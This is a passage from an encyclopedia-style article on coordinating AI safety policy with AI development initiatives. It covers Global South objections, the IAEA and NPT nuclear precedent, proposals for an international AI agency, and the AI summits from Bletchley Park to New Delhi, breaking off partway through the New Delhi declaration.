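# Coordination between AI safety policy and international AI development initiatives

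## Two policy aims and the ways they can be coordinated

Governments and international organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) policy to try to prevent harm from AI systems and to spread AI and its benefits, especially to poorer countries. Coordination between these two broad aims can range from a shared conference to a single agency responsible for both. AI has risen quickly on the diplomatic agenda. Five delegations raised it at the United Nations in 2022 and 128 did so in 2026, according to Bangladesh's foreign minister in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

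Safety policy consists of public measures to prevent serious harm from AI systems, such as testing, incident reporting, release conditions and security controls. In the European Union, for example, suppliers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026) notes in its *Preliminary Report*. The panel is a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025.

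A development initiative is a programme to spread the building, use or benefits of AI through funding, infrastructure, training, exports or aid. "Development" here means economic development. One such initiative is Nigeria's N-ATLAS, an open-source multilingual language model, which *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) presents as an example for other countries. Much of this work is called capacity-building, which means giving a country the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI.

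Different offices usually handle the two kinds of policy, largely because the work differs. A reporting duty needs a regulator with legal power over companies and staff who can tell a serious malfunction from a trivial one. A national language model needs text and speech data, engineers, funding and compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips, for training and running models). So safety tends to go to a market regulator, a security agency or a science ministry, with money from the national budget. Development tends to go to a digital-economy ministry or an aid agency, often with help from development banks and companies. The British government, for example, set up its AI safety institute, a technical body that tests models and studies their risks, inside its science and technology department, while its Foreign Office runs most of the aid budget. Safety offices employ machine-learning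 and security specialists, while development offices employ economists, health planners and telecoms engineers.

The split also runs between countries. The Chinese-led World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes technologically advanced states as concerned with breakthroughs, competitive advantage and security risks, and developing states as concerned with access, capacity and local uses. This difference is unsurprising because the industry is concentrated in two countries. According to the UN panel, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Most governments have no domestic frontier developer (a maker of the most capable current general-purpose models) to regulate, but they have a great deal of foreign technology to adopt.

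### Why the aims can support each other

One argument for joining the aims is that people stop using AI they don't trust. A hospital that finds a dangerous error in its diagnostic software will stop using it, and other hospitals nearby may never start. The UN panel argues more generally that failure to address the risks undermines a society's ability to reap the benefits. As a claim about all AI use, this is hard to reconcile with the panel's own figures. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and they have continued to use it as the documented harms have grown. Users also tend to mistake a confident answer for a reliable one, so misplaced trust may be a bigger problem than lost trust with consumer chatbots. The argument is probably strongest for public services, where one official decides for thousands of users and is accountable for failures.

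Better evidence comes from cases where a safeguard changed how much people gained. The panel describes a 2025 randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without AI, while students with a tutoring system that gave only guided hints and step-by-step reasoning did 127% better. In a later assessment, the ordinary chatbot's users underperformed, but this loss was smaller among students given hints. Bad tutoring is a milder harm than those that safety policy usually targets, but the experiment is a clear example of a restriction that made the technology more useful to its intended users.

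The other argument starts from a shortage of expertise. According to the *Preliminary Report*, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and so depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt. A government in that position can copy an EU safety law but have nobody to apply it. It also cannot count on tests run elsewhere for protection. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) explains that researchers and practitioners in poorer countries often take models "off the shelf", with safety filters designed in English, while people talk to those models in mixtures such as Hindi-English or in languages with little training data. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in such languages.

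Money for local skills therefore buys some of both aims. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and the panel credits the result partly to a care network that already existed and gave patients their follow-up treatment. A clinician at the follow-up appointment is also the person best placed to notice that the software was wrong. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, draws the same connection in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026): for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. ("Global South" is the usual term in UN debates for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific.)

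### Where they conflict

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues set out the economics of AI safety. A company that makes its system safer pays the whole cost, while the protection extends to everyone, including competitors. Each company and each state can therefore hope to rely on the others' precautions, and together they spend too little. The incentive is weaker still for a poor country, which may gain more from deploying AI quickly than from deploying it carefully. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) also notes that public debt leaves little room for expensive AI programmes of any kind. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could raise Sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over a decade, under the right conditions. If that gain arrived evenly, a safety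 rule that delayed adoption by one year would leave output roughly 0.4% lower in each year of the decade. That loss could easily be worth accepting for a rule that prevents a serious accident, but not for one that only adds unread paperwork.

Wider access can also spread dangerous capabilities. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt, are the clearest example. They are very attractive for development because sensitive data can stay in the country, local engineers can fit the model to local needs, and the producer cannot revoke access. Each of these advantages also makes safety harder to ensure. The UN panel observes that users can remove the safeguards through further training, and that the producer can neither see misuse nor stop it.

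How much this matters depends on the models' capabilities, which were considerable by 2026. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. Developers gave only a select group of organisations access to such models. In June 2026 officials from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that new AI was about to strengthen offensive hacking, according to Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* (2026). But defenders can use the same capabilities to find and fix flaws. In iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, security specialists object that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage. A bank in a country outside the select group faces that disadvantage despite having had no part in the decision.

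A less obvious conflict arises within safety research, because some research that makes AI safer also makes it more powerful. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, helps inspectors look for hidden faults, but it may also help engineers build stronger systems. Work on reliability removes errors, and paying customers also want fewer errors. Blomquist and colleagues see the same overlap between safety and capability in more advanced alignment research (making a model pursue the goals its makers intend), evaluations that themselves need sophisticated AI reasoning, and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI work that people could not check unaided). They contrast these with work that has little effect on capabilities: tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols,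 incident-response procedures, documentation standards, auditing tools, shutdown mechanisms and access controls.

The boundary is not firm. The paper gives interpretability as an example of entanglement, but a few pages later it lists interpretability tools among the work that can be credibly separated. Two practical problems follow. A state that fears a rival will hesitate to share safety methods that might strengthen it, and a company can describe ordinary product improvement as safety research, which is known as "safety-washing". The paper suggests using trusted intermediaries, or selective disclosure that holds back sensitive technical details.

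The overlap is less of an obstacle to cooperation with poorer countries than it first appears. Most of what a new regulator needs early on is on the separable list: a way to record incidents, a test in the local language, and a rule about who may use a system and how to shut it off. Sharing these gives away very little. The hard cases involve the few states and companies working at the frontier, which are also the ones in strategic competition.

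### The objection from the Global South

Many governments outside the leading AI countries suspect that safety can serve as a reason to withhold technology from them. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes this charge sharply, describing current policy as security through scarcity, which poorer nations experience as "enforced technological underdevelopment". It argues that a rule that starts official oversight at a compute threshold becomes a barrier to local developers and pushes countries into renting AI from foreign firms. The World Internet Conference attacks export controls and "technological blockades" on similar grounds, though this Chinese-led body has an interest here because China is a principal target of such controls.

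Blomquist and colleagues point to a precedent in the climate negotiations. Developing countries feared that limits on emissions would stop them from industrialising, so the UN climate convention included the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". The complaint is also about who writes the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" and should not simply receive norms that they had little part in writing, Dunya News reports. The UN panel cites a count of 118 countries, most in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

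One argument for including safety in AI development policy is that poorer countries have more to lose from unsafe AI. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) holds that some of the risks fall disproportionately on them, and the UN panel agrees, citing weaker local defences against misuse. It gives the example of mobile-money fraud in East Africa conducted in a local language, which safeguards from elsewhere may not fit. Even *The LLM Mirage* calls for attention to harms already present, such as automated over-policing and the use of imported systems to suppress dissent, and does not argue for doing without safety. Some small states want more control than suppliers now offer. At the AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that a government should be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, according to allAfrica's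 *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

The objection therefore does not succeed against safety policy as such, but it has real force against particular measures. It has less force against compute thresholds, since very few developers outside the United States and China train models large enough to reach one. Restrictions on chips and on finished models are more open to the objection because they bind countries that had no say in them and need not offer anything in return. Some defenders of strict rules answer that safe AI will eventually enrich every economy. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that a developing country's government could justify waiting for that to happen.

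### Four forms of coordination

Governments have four main ways to bring the two aims together.

- A shared forum puts officials who work on safety and officials who work on development into the same discussion. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, 111 of the participating countries had never before joined any discussion on AI, by Secretary-General António Guterres's count.
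- A shared institution with a dual mandate has a duty both to promote a technology and to control its dangers. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines inspections with technical assistance.
- Conditional access means that a country or company gets AI technology, funds or a market only if it accepts safety commitments. In a message to the Bridgetown summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that AI companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, before they could enter markets.
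- Shared evidence and testing gives both sides the same facts to work from. The UN panel has a mandate to assess the risks of AI and also to help improve capacity-building, as South Centre (2026) points out.

These forms of coordination can overlap, and they differ widely in strength. A forum places almost no obligations on its members. Conditional access provides the most leverage, but only to whoever controls the supply or the market. Mottley wanted the power to switch a model off to be "a condition of the sale", which would let the buyer set the terms instead of the seller, who usually does. A small country can demand that only if the seller needs its business or if it buys together with others.

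Without any of these four forms of coordination, AI safety policy and development initiatives proceed separately. Suppose an aid agency pays for a health chatbot in Hausa, while a safety institute in a rich country tests the underlying model in English. Even if both do their jobs well, the institute never sees the errors that matter to the patients, the agency has no reason to ask for the test results, and nobody is responsible for the gap.

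### Four questions for judging a case

Whether an arrangement has brought the two aims together depends on four facts. The first is which body has a mandate to pursue both aims, or at least to pursue one and consult the people who pursue the other. The second is who pays, because a safety requirement without funds for the countries that must meet it can work as a barrier to entry, and a funder's priorities tend to become the programme's. The third is whether the arrangement has binding force, which can come from a treaty, a statute or a contract, and which depends on what happens to a party that breaks its commitments. The fourth, and the hardest to establish, is what changed in practice, such as whether a test altered a purchase, a regulator hired staff, chips arrived or a company held back a release. The UN panel found dozens of governance instruments for AI in use around the world but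 little measurement of their effects.

A joint declaration settles none of these by itself. Diplomats can put safety in one paragraph and access in the next, so that each delegation gets the text it wanted. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, similarly said in a video message to Bridgetown that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" and that its spread, especially in the Global South, had to speed up. Both statements may be true, but officials can't tell from them what to do. The declarations of the AI summits since 2023 have also been voluntary, so a government could sign one without changing its plans. A declaration does matter when it leads to further work. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, grew out of a mandate from the first of those summits, at Bletchley Park in England.

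## The nuclear precedent of one agency for promotion and safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for a dual mandate. It helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation, and sends inspectors to check that they are not using it to make weapons.

In *Atoms for Peace* (1953), a speech to the UN General Assembly, President Dwight D. Eisenhower proposed an international agency to which the nuclear powers would give part of their uranium and fissionable material (the material that sustains a chain reaction). The agency would guard the material and allocate it for use in agriculture, medicine and electricity generation in countries short of power. Eisenhower expected nuclear knowledge to reach other nations in time, "possibly all others", so secrecy could not be a lasting policy. The plan left worldwide inspection for later, which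 Eisenhower considered an advantage because the great powers could start without the suspicion that talk of inspection aroused.

The Statute of the IAEA, in force since 1957, requires the agency both to spread the benefits of atomic energy, with attention to the special needs of poorer regions, and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. But its inspectors could go only where the agency had supplied something or where states had asked for them. A country that bought a reactor directly from another government could avoid inspection. Many countries bought directly, and the large shared stock of nuclear material that Eisenhower had imagined never came about.

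The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, closed much of this gap. Article III obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those the IAEA did not assist. Article IV recognises the right of all members to peaceful nuclear energy and commits those that can to share equipment, materials and information, with consideration for developing regions. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 kept their weapons and promised to negotiate on disarmament. They place civilian sites under inspection only by voluntary offer, as the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains. States outside the treaty have agreements that cover particular items.

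### How a safeguards agreement works

In this field, "safeguards" are checks against diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The agency handles protection against accidents separately. For an NPT member without nuclear weapons, the safeguards process has five steps.

1. The state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which follows a standard model text.
2. It sets up a national accounting system, declares its opening stock of nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each facility.
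3. Plant operators record every receipt, shipment and loss, and the state reports the changes to Vienna.
4. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They count and weigh items, take samples, attach seals and install cameras. They plan their visits around the amount that might be enough for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.
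5. Each year the agency decides whether it can conclude that the declared material is still in peaceful use. If it can't, its Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, can report the country to the UN Security Council.

The aim of safeguards, according to the American non-profit NTI, is to detect diversion of nuclear material in time and to deter it through the risk of early detection. Inspectors have no power to seize material or close a plant.

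Iraq exposed the main weakness of the original system. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a secret weapons programme there, although they had been visiting the country's declared sites for years. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. In a June statement to the board, the EU (2026) called such protocols indispensable for showing that a country has no hidden activities, and noted that the agency had reached that conclusion for 75 states.

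In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites. It reached conclusions for 175 of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The other 15 states have very little nuclear material and still use an old form of agreement that gives the agency too little authority to verify anything.

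Iran shows how much a legal duty depends on the inspected state's cooperation. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has kept inspectors out of them since then. The IAEA (2026) reported to its board that it had warned Iran in January 2026 that it could not rule out diversion without declarations and access. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable. The EU insists that Iran's agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it. By November, the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and a stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, was still unaccounted for, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The agency has reported that it does not know where the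 uranium is, which is as much as its mandate allows.

### How a technical cooperation project works

The IAEA's development work begins with a request. A health ministry that wants a radiotherapy centre, for instance, sends the agency a short outline of the project. For projects in 2028–2029, the IAEA set a deadline of 31 May 2026, 19 months before the earliest could begin, and advised each country to plan around its allocation from the previous cycle. IAEA officials then design and appraise the project with the country. Under the Statute, the agency may send experts to examine the project on site, and the board considers whether it is useful and feasible and has adequate plans, funding and technical staff.

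Article XI of the Statute, reprinted in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974), requires the recipient to promise that the help will serve no military purpose and to accept the relevant safeguards on the project. The Statute also forbids the agency to attach political, economic or military conditions that are incompatible with the Statute's provisions. A donor cannot use the programme to demand a UN vote or a trade concession, as it can with its own bilateral aid.

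*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) shows that the agency planned to spend similar amounts on safeguards and promotion in 2026. It budgeted €171.4 million for nuclear verification, or 39% of its €436.1 million operational regular budget. It budgeted about €160 million for technical cooperation, with €31.1 million from the regular budget for management and a separate €129.1 million for projects. The project funding is less secure. Members must pay the regular budget according to a fixed scale, but the Technical Cooperation Fund, the main source of project money, depends on voluntary contributions. In 2024, 111 of the IAEA's 177 members paid their full share of the fund's €96 million target, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing.

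This difference causes a yearly argument. The G77 (2026), the main group of developing countries at the UN, noted that the fund's target for 2027 was €98 million and called the allocations too low. The EU (2026) also supports technical cooperation, but singles out inspections as a legal obligation that will probably need more money as the amount of nuclear material grows. Both groups object to budgets that stay fixed in euros while prices rise; the G77 puts the resulting cut at 3.8% a year. The Statute gives promotion and inspection equal standing, but inspection has the stronger claim to funding in a shortage because it is a treaty obligation.

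Most of the project money has little to do with reactors. Human health, chiefly cancer care, gets €35.2 million of the 2026 total, and food and agriculture get €17.6 million. Nuclear power gets €6.9 million, and the nuclear fuel cycle and waste together get €3.1 million, or just over 2% of the total. Most of the agency's aid therefore goes to fields other than the technology that inspectors worry about most.

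### Two failures in 1974

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied as development aid under a 1956 agreement, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not give outside inspectors the right to check. India described the test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking that promise. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. The main nuclear exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls.

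The episode, often described as a failure of Atoms for Peace, was a failure of the bilateral aid that grew up around the idea. We can learn less from it about the IAEA's bargain, because India had not joined the NPT and CIRUS was not under the agency's safeguards. The contract failed because "peaceful" had no agreed meaning and nobody could verify compliance. The NPT avoids the first problem by banning all nuclear explosive devices for members without nuclear weapons, whatever their stated purpose. The case also shows how little a supplier can do after delivery. Canada could withhold fuel, parts and advice, but the reactor and the Indian engineers' experience stayed in India.

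The other failure was in domestic regulation. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage a private nuclear power industry, license its reactors and protect the public from them. By the early 1970s, critics in Congress and among scientists accused the commission of regulating too leniently the industry it was trying to build. A long dispute over emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop a reactor core from melting, had also damaged its reputation. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Licensing and safety went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while research and promotion went to an energy agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

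The IAEA has kept a combination that the United States gave up, most likely because the IAEA has much less power over the industry. It doesn't license reactors, and its safety standards apply only to its own operations and to projects it assists, unless a state asks for more. Its inspectors also have little reason to be lenient with a country because colleagues are funding a cancer clinic there. The conflict of interest was much greater in the United States, where the same commissioners wanted reactors built and decided whether they were safe.

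### Whether civilian aid spreads weapons

The bargain would defeat its own purpose if civilian help made weapons programmes more likely. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, tested this in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) with data on more than 2,000 bilateral nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann compared countries year by year, controlling for other likely causes such as wealth, security threats and alliances. Countries that received more civilian help were more likely both to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb. The link was strongest for countries that faced an international crisis after receiving the help. Fuhrmann argues that trained staff and working facilities make a weapons programme look cheaper and more likely to succeed, so a frightened government is more tempted to try.

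In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own aid, using its records of technical cooperation since 1972 and separating projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle from the rest. They found that fuel-cycle assistance was a statistically and substantively significant factor in decisions to seek nuclear weapons. This finding is more troubling for the dual mandate than Fuhrmann's because the IAEA provided this assistance and also carries out inspections.

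Critics dispute what causes the pattern. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian technology first, so the ambition may explain the aid. In an exchange with Fuhrmann in the journal *International Security* in 2010, Christoph Bluth and others questioned whether the agreements had led to the weapons programmes. Matthew Kroenig's work suggests that the danger comes mainly from sensitive assistance, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material or plants to enrich uranium and extract plutonium. Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. In Miller's account, such programmes add technical skill but also make a secret weapons effort easier to notice and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

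The dispute is hard to settle because there are so few cases. About twenty states have seriously pursued nuclear weapons, and ten have built them. Across more than a hundred countries and five decades, the chance that a given country starts pursuing them in a given year is roughly 0.3%. Even if aid doubled that chance, more than 99% of recipients would not start a weapons program in any given year, and reclassifying two or three countries could change a study's result. Help close to the fuel cycle probably carries a real risk, while help with radiotherapy or crop breeding probably carries very little. Kroenig's distinction and Brown and Kaplow's are both consistent with this, as is the agency's current spending.

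Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people feared. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned of a world with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s; there are nine today. Inspections are only part of the reason, since American alliances and pressure also dissuaded several governments from building weapons. North Korea is the clearest case against the safeguards system. Inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts in 1992, but it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

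### An IAEA for AI

Interest in a nuclear-style body for AI has continued through 2026. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, published in September, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), a former Irish president and a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, urged governments to build on their experience with earlier global risks, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases.

Belfield (2024) sets out one of the more detailed designs in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. National governments would first require frontier developers to give notice of large training runs, protect their models from theft, report on their data centres and share safety tests. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. Its dual mandate would be to promote research, access and benefit sharing (helping other countries to gain from AI),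 and to develop safeguards and check compliance. Belfield would build the agency gradually from the existing AI safety institutes and summits, starting with joint model tests and common safeguards and moving on to trial inspections of data centres. Countries outside the system would lose access to advanced chips. Some of the groundwork has since disappeared, including an American executive order on AI reporting that President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

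*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes two separate organisations. One would set safety standards and possibly monitor compliance. The other, a partnership of governments and companies similar to the vaccine alliance Gavi, would give poorer countries access to advanced AI. The history of the Atomic Energy Commission supports this separation if the safety body would license models. If it would only inspect them, the IAEA's experience suggests that one agency can manage both jobs, provided that most of its aid goes to projects such as health tools and language data rather than to the most dangerous systems. A single agency also gives countries with little to inspect a reason to join and pay.

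Belfield's case for extending nuclear-style inspection to AI rests on hardware. Frontier training needs huge data centres, and many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers. An inspector could find such a data centre and count its chips, but finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Nuclear inspectors can take samples and measure the dangerous material itself. Belfield describes one proposal for AI that would send random cryptographic challenges to chips and treat a late answer as a sign of an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn that a chip was busy, but not what it was computing.

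The amount of hardware that matters also shrinks over time, in a way that the amount of plutonium in a bomb does not. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, in four years a model that needs a giant data centre today could be trained with a hundredth of the compute. Belfield accepts that the scheme would be much less compelling if better algorithms made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

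Copying is a more serious difficulty. Nuclear accounting works because stolen material is missing from the inventory. Copying a model's trained parameters leaves the original in place, so no inventory would show a loss. India needed a reactor, a separation plant and well over a decade to turn Canadian help into a bomb, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can run a leaked model within hours. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy considers an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). The objection is strongest for open-weight models. It is weaker for models that stay on the developer's servers, because the supplier can cut off a user at once, which Canada could not do with India's reactor near Mumbai.

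The nuclear system has dealt with private ownership for decades, and AI safeguards would have to do so too, because companies, not governments, hold the leading models. Private utilities own many reactors, and a safeguards agreement makes the state responsible for their records and for inspectors' access. A government could take on the same responsibility for AI companies through its licensing law, and Belfield counts only five to ten relevant firms. Promotion would be harder to fund. The IAEA's total planned resources for 2026, including money not yet raised, were €759 million, while Belfield expected a single frontier training run to cost billions of dollars before long. An agency on that scale could pay for training people and for local applications, but it could not build a frontier model for its poorer members.

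The NPT largely exempted states that already had nuclear weapons from compulsory inspection and placed the burden on the rest. An AI agency with the same exemption would leave out the United States and China, which train nearly all frontier models. To cover them, it would need both governments to admit inspectors to their companies' data centres. An offer of technology drew developing countries into the NPT. A similar offer might help persuade China, which wants advanced American chips, but it would give the United States little reason to agree.

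## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments' most visible joint effort on AI has been a series of summits. The series has no treaty, permanent secretariat or budget of its own, and governments have not built an AI agency with the IAEA's powers. Each host chooses the summit's name, subject and guests, finds the money and leads the drafting of the closing text. The summits cover both AI safety and access to AI, but the balance between them changes with the host. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces a shift from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023, through Seoul and Paris, to the practical impact of AI in New Delhi in February 2026.

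The main texts show how much the summits' subject changed. The percentages below are rough shares of each text's words. The remainder covers general principles, procedure and other subjects such as energy and jobs.

| Summit | Endorsers of the main text | African states among them | Safety and security | Access and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 3 | 70% | 15% |
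| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 0 | 25% | 20% |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 7 | 9% | 20% |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 12 | 11% | 50% |

### Bletchley Park and the aid announced beside it

Britain called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit and focused it on frontier models. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the United States, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and 23 other countries agreed that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to base national policies on it, including better safety tests and more expertise inside government.

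The same countries used weaker language about development. They said they "welcome" policies that could help developing countries strengthen their AI capacity, but did not resolve to pay for any. The summit's practical results were also mostly about safety. In a statement to the UK Parliament, a minister listed a report on the state of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the new British safety institute, and the safety policies that leading companies had published at the government's urging.

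In a separate announcement alongside the summit, Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, presented an £80 million development programme, AI for Development, which would begin in Africa. The Foreign Office promised £38 million of this. Its partners were the Gates Foundation, the United States, African institutions and Canada, through its public research funder, the International Development Research Centre. Together they aimed to create or expand at least eight AI research labs at African universities, help at least ten countries write rules for AI, and make the technology useful to speakers of 46 African languages.

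This early attempt to link aid to a safety summit did so only loosely. Recipients did not have to endorse the declaration or meet any safety standard. The money came from the aid budget, which was separate from the safety institute's budget; the institute's predecessor had started with £100 million. One team therefore tested frontier models in London while another paid for labs and language data in Africa, and they were not required to plan their work together.

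The programme did go on to fund useful work, including university labs, research on national AI policies, and the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which collects the text and speech data that developers need to build tools in African languages. At the New Delhi summit, Britain added a computing hub at the University of Cape Town and an observatory for AI policy in Asia. Some of this work also serves safety, because testers need the same language data. However, the funding depends on aid budgets. The United States closed its aid agency in 2025, and Britain decided to cut its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027.

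### Company promises at Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), leaders described the three qualities in its title as "inter-related goals" and gave safety and access about equal space. The ten countries that signed were all rich. The leaders also agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, adopted a second statement, which China did not sign.

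The most concrete promises at Seoul came from companies. Sixteen developers from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to do the following:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before and during training, and before release;
- define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without further safeguards;
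- explain how it would keep its models below those thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not;
- publish a safety framework covering these points before the Paris summit.

Around a dozen companies had published a framework by the spring of 2025, including a few that joined after Seoul. Signatories that did not publish one faced no penalty. Each company set its own thresholds and could change them later, so the promise not to deploy was only as strict as the company wanted. The commitments still had an effect beyond the summit, as a September 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a similar safety framework.

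Technology companies also signed a separate text on the benefits of AI, the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024), in which they accepted a role in supporting social progress and improving people's lives through AI products and services. This pledge is much harder to check than the safety commitments, because a company can claim to have complied just by continuing to sell its products.

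The ministers wanted governments to work out shared thresholds for severe risks in time to discuss them at the next summit, in Paris, so that companies would not be the only ones deciding which risks were intolerable. France did not include this work in the main Paris text, and no other government could require it to.

### Public-interest funding and two refusals in Paris

France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and chaired it with India. The joint statement, in the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists access to AI and reducing digital divides first among its priorities. Safety has one short paragraph near the end, where governments praise the work of Bletchley Park and Seoul, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", the only risk they name as such.

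The main development initiative in Paris was a platform for public-interest AI, meaning AI that serves public needs the market neglects. It became an organisation called Current AI, which started with $400 million in commitments and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its backers included the governments of France, Germany, India, Kenya and Nigeria, along with foundations and companies such as Google and Salesforce. The joint statement lists data, model development, auditing, compute, talent and technical assistance among the areas the platform would support.

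Auditing is on that list next to compute, so a single funder could pay for both a health model in a neglected language and an independent check on it. This links development and safety more closely than Britain had at Bletchley Park, although the statement sets no minimum share for safety work. ROOST, a smaller project launched in Paris, applied the idea directly, raising $27 million to give away software that helps online services detect child abuse material and other harmful content. Both sums were small beside the €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI that President Macron announced the same week.

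Fifty-eight countries backed the statement at first, and Climate Action later counted 61. Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Their reasons differed. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry and that the United States had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, which the drafters had largely left out.

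Some in the industry also wanted the summit to do more on safety. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity" and urged governments to move faster on security risks. The Paris summit involved many more countries than the one at Bletchley Park and raised new money for public uses of AI, but the United States, home to most frontier developers, did not sign its declaration.

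### The seven pillars of the New Delhi declaration

India held the first summit in the series to take place in a developing country, and called it the AI Impact Summit. In the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), each of seven "chakras", or pillars, comes with one or more shared resources:

- **Democratising AI resources:** a charter on wider access to the basic resources for AI and support for local innovation.
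- **Economic growth and social good:** the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses of AI for other countries to copy and expand.
- **Secure and trusted AI:** the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices, with a guidance note.
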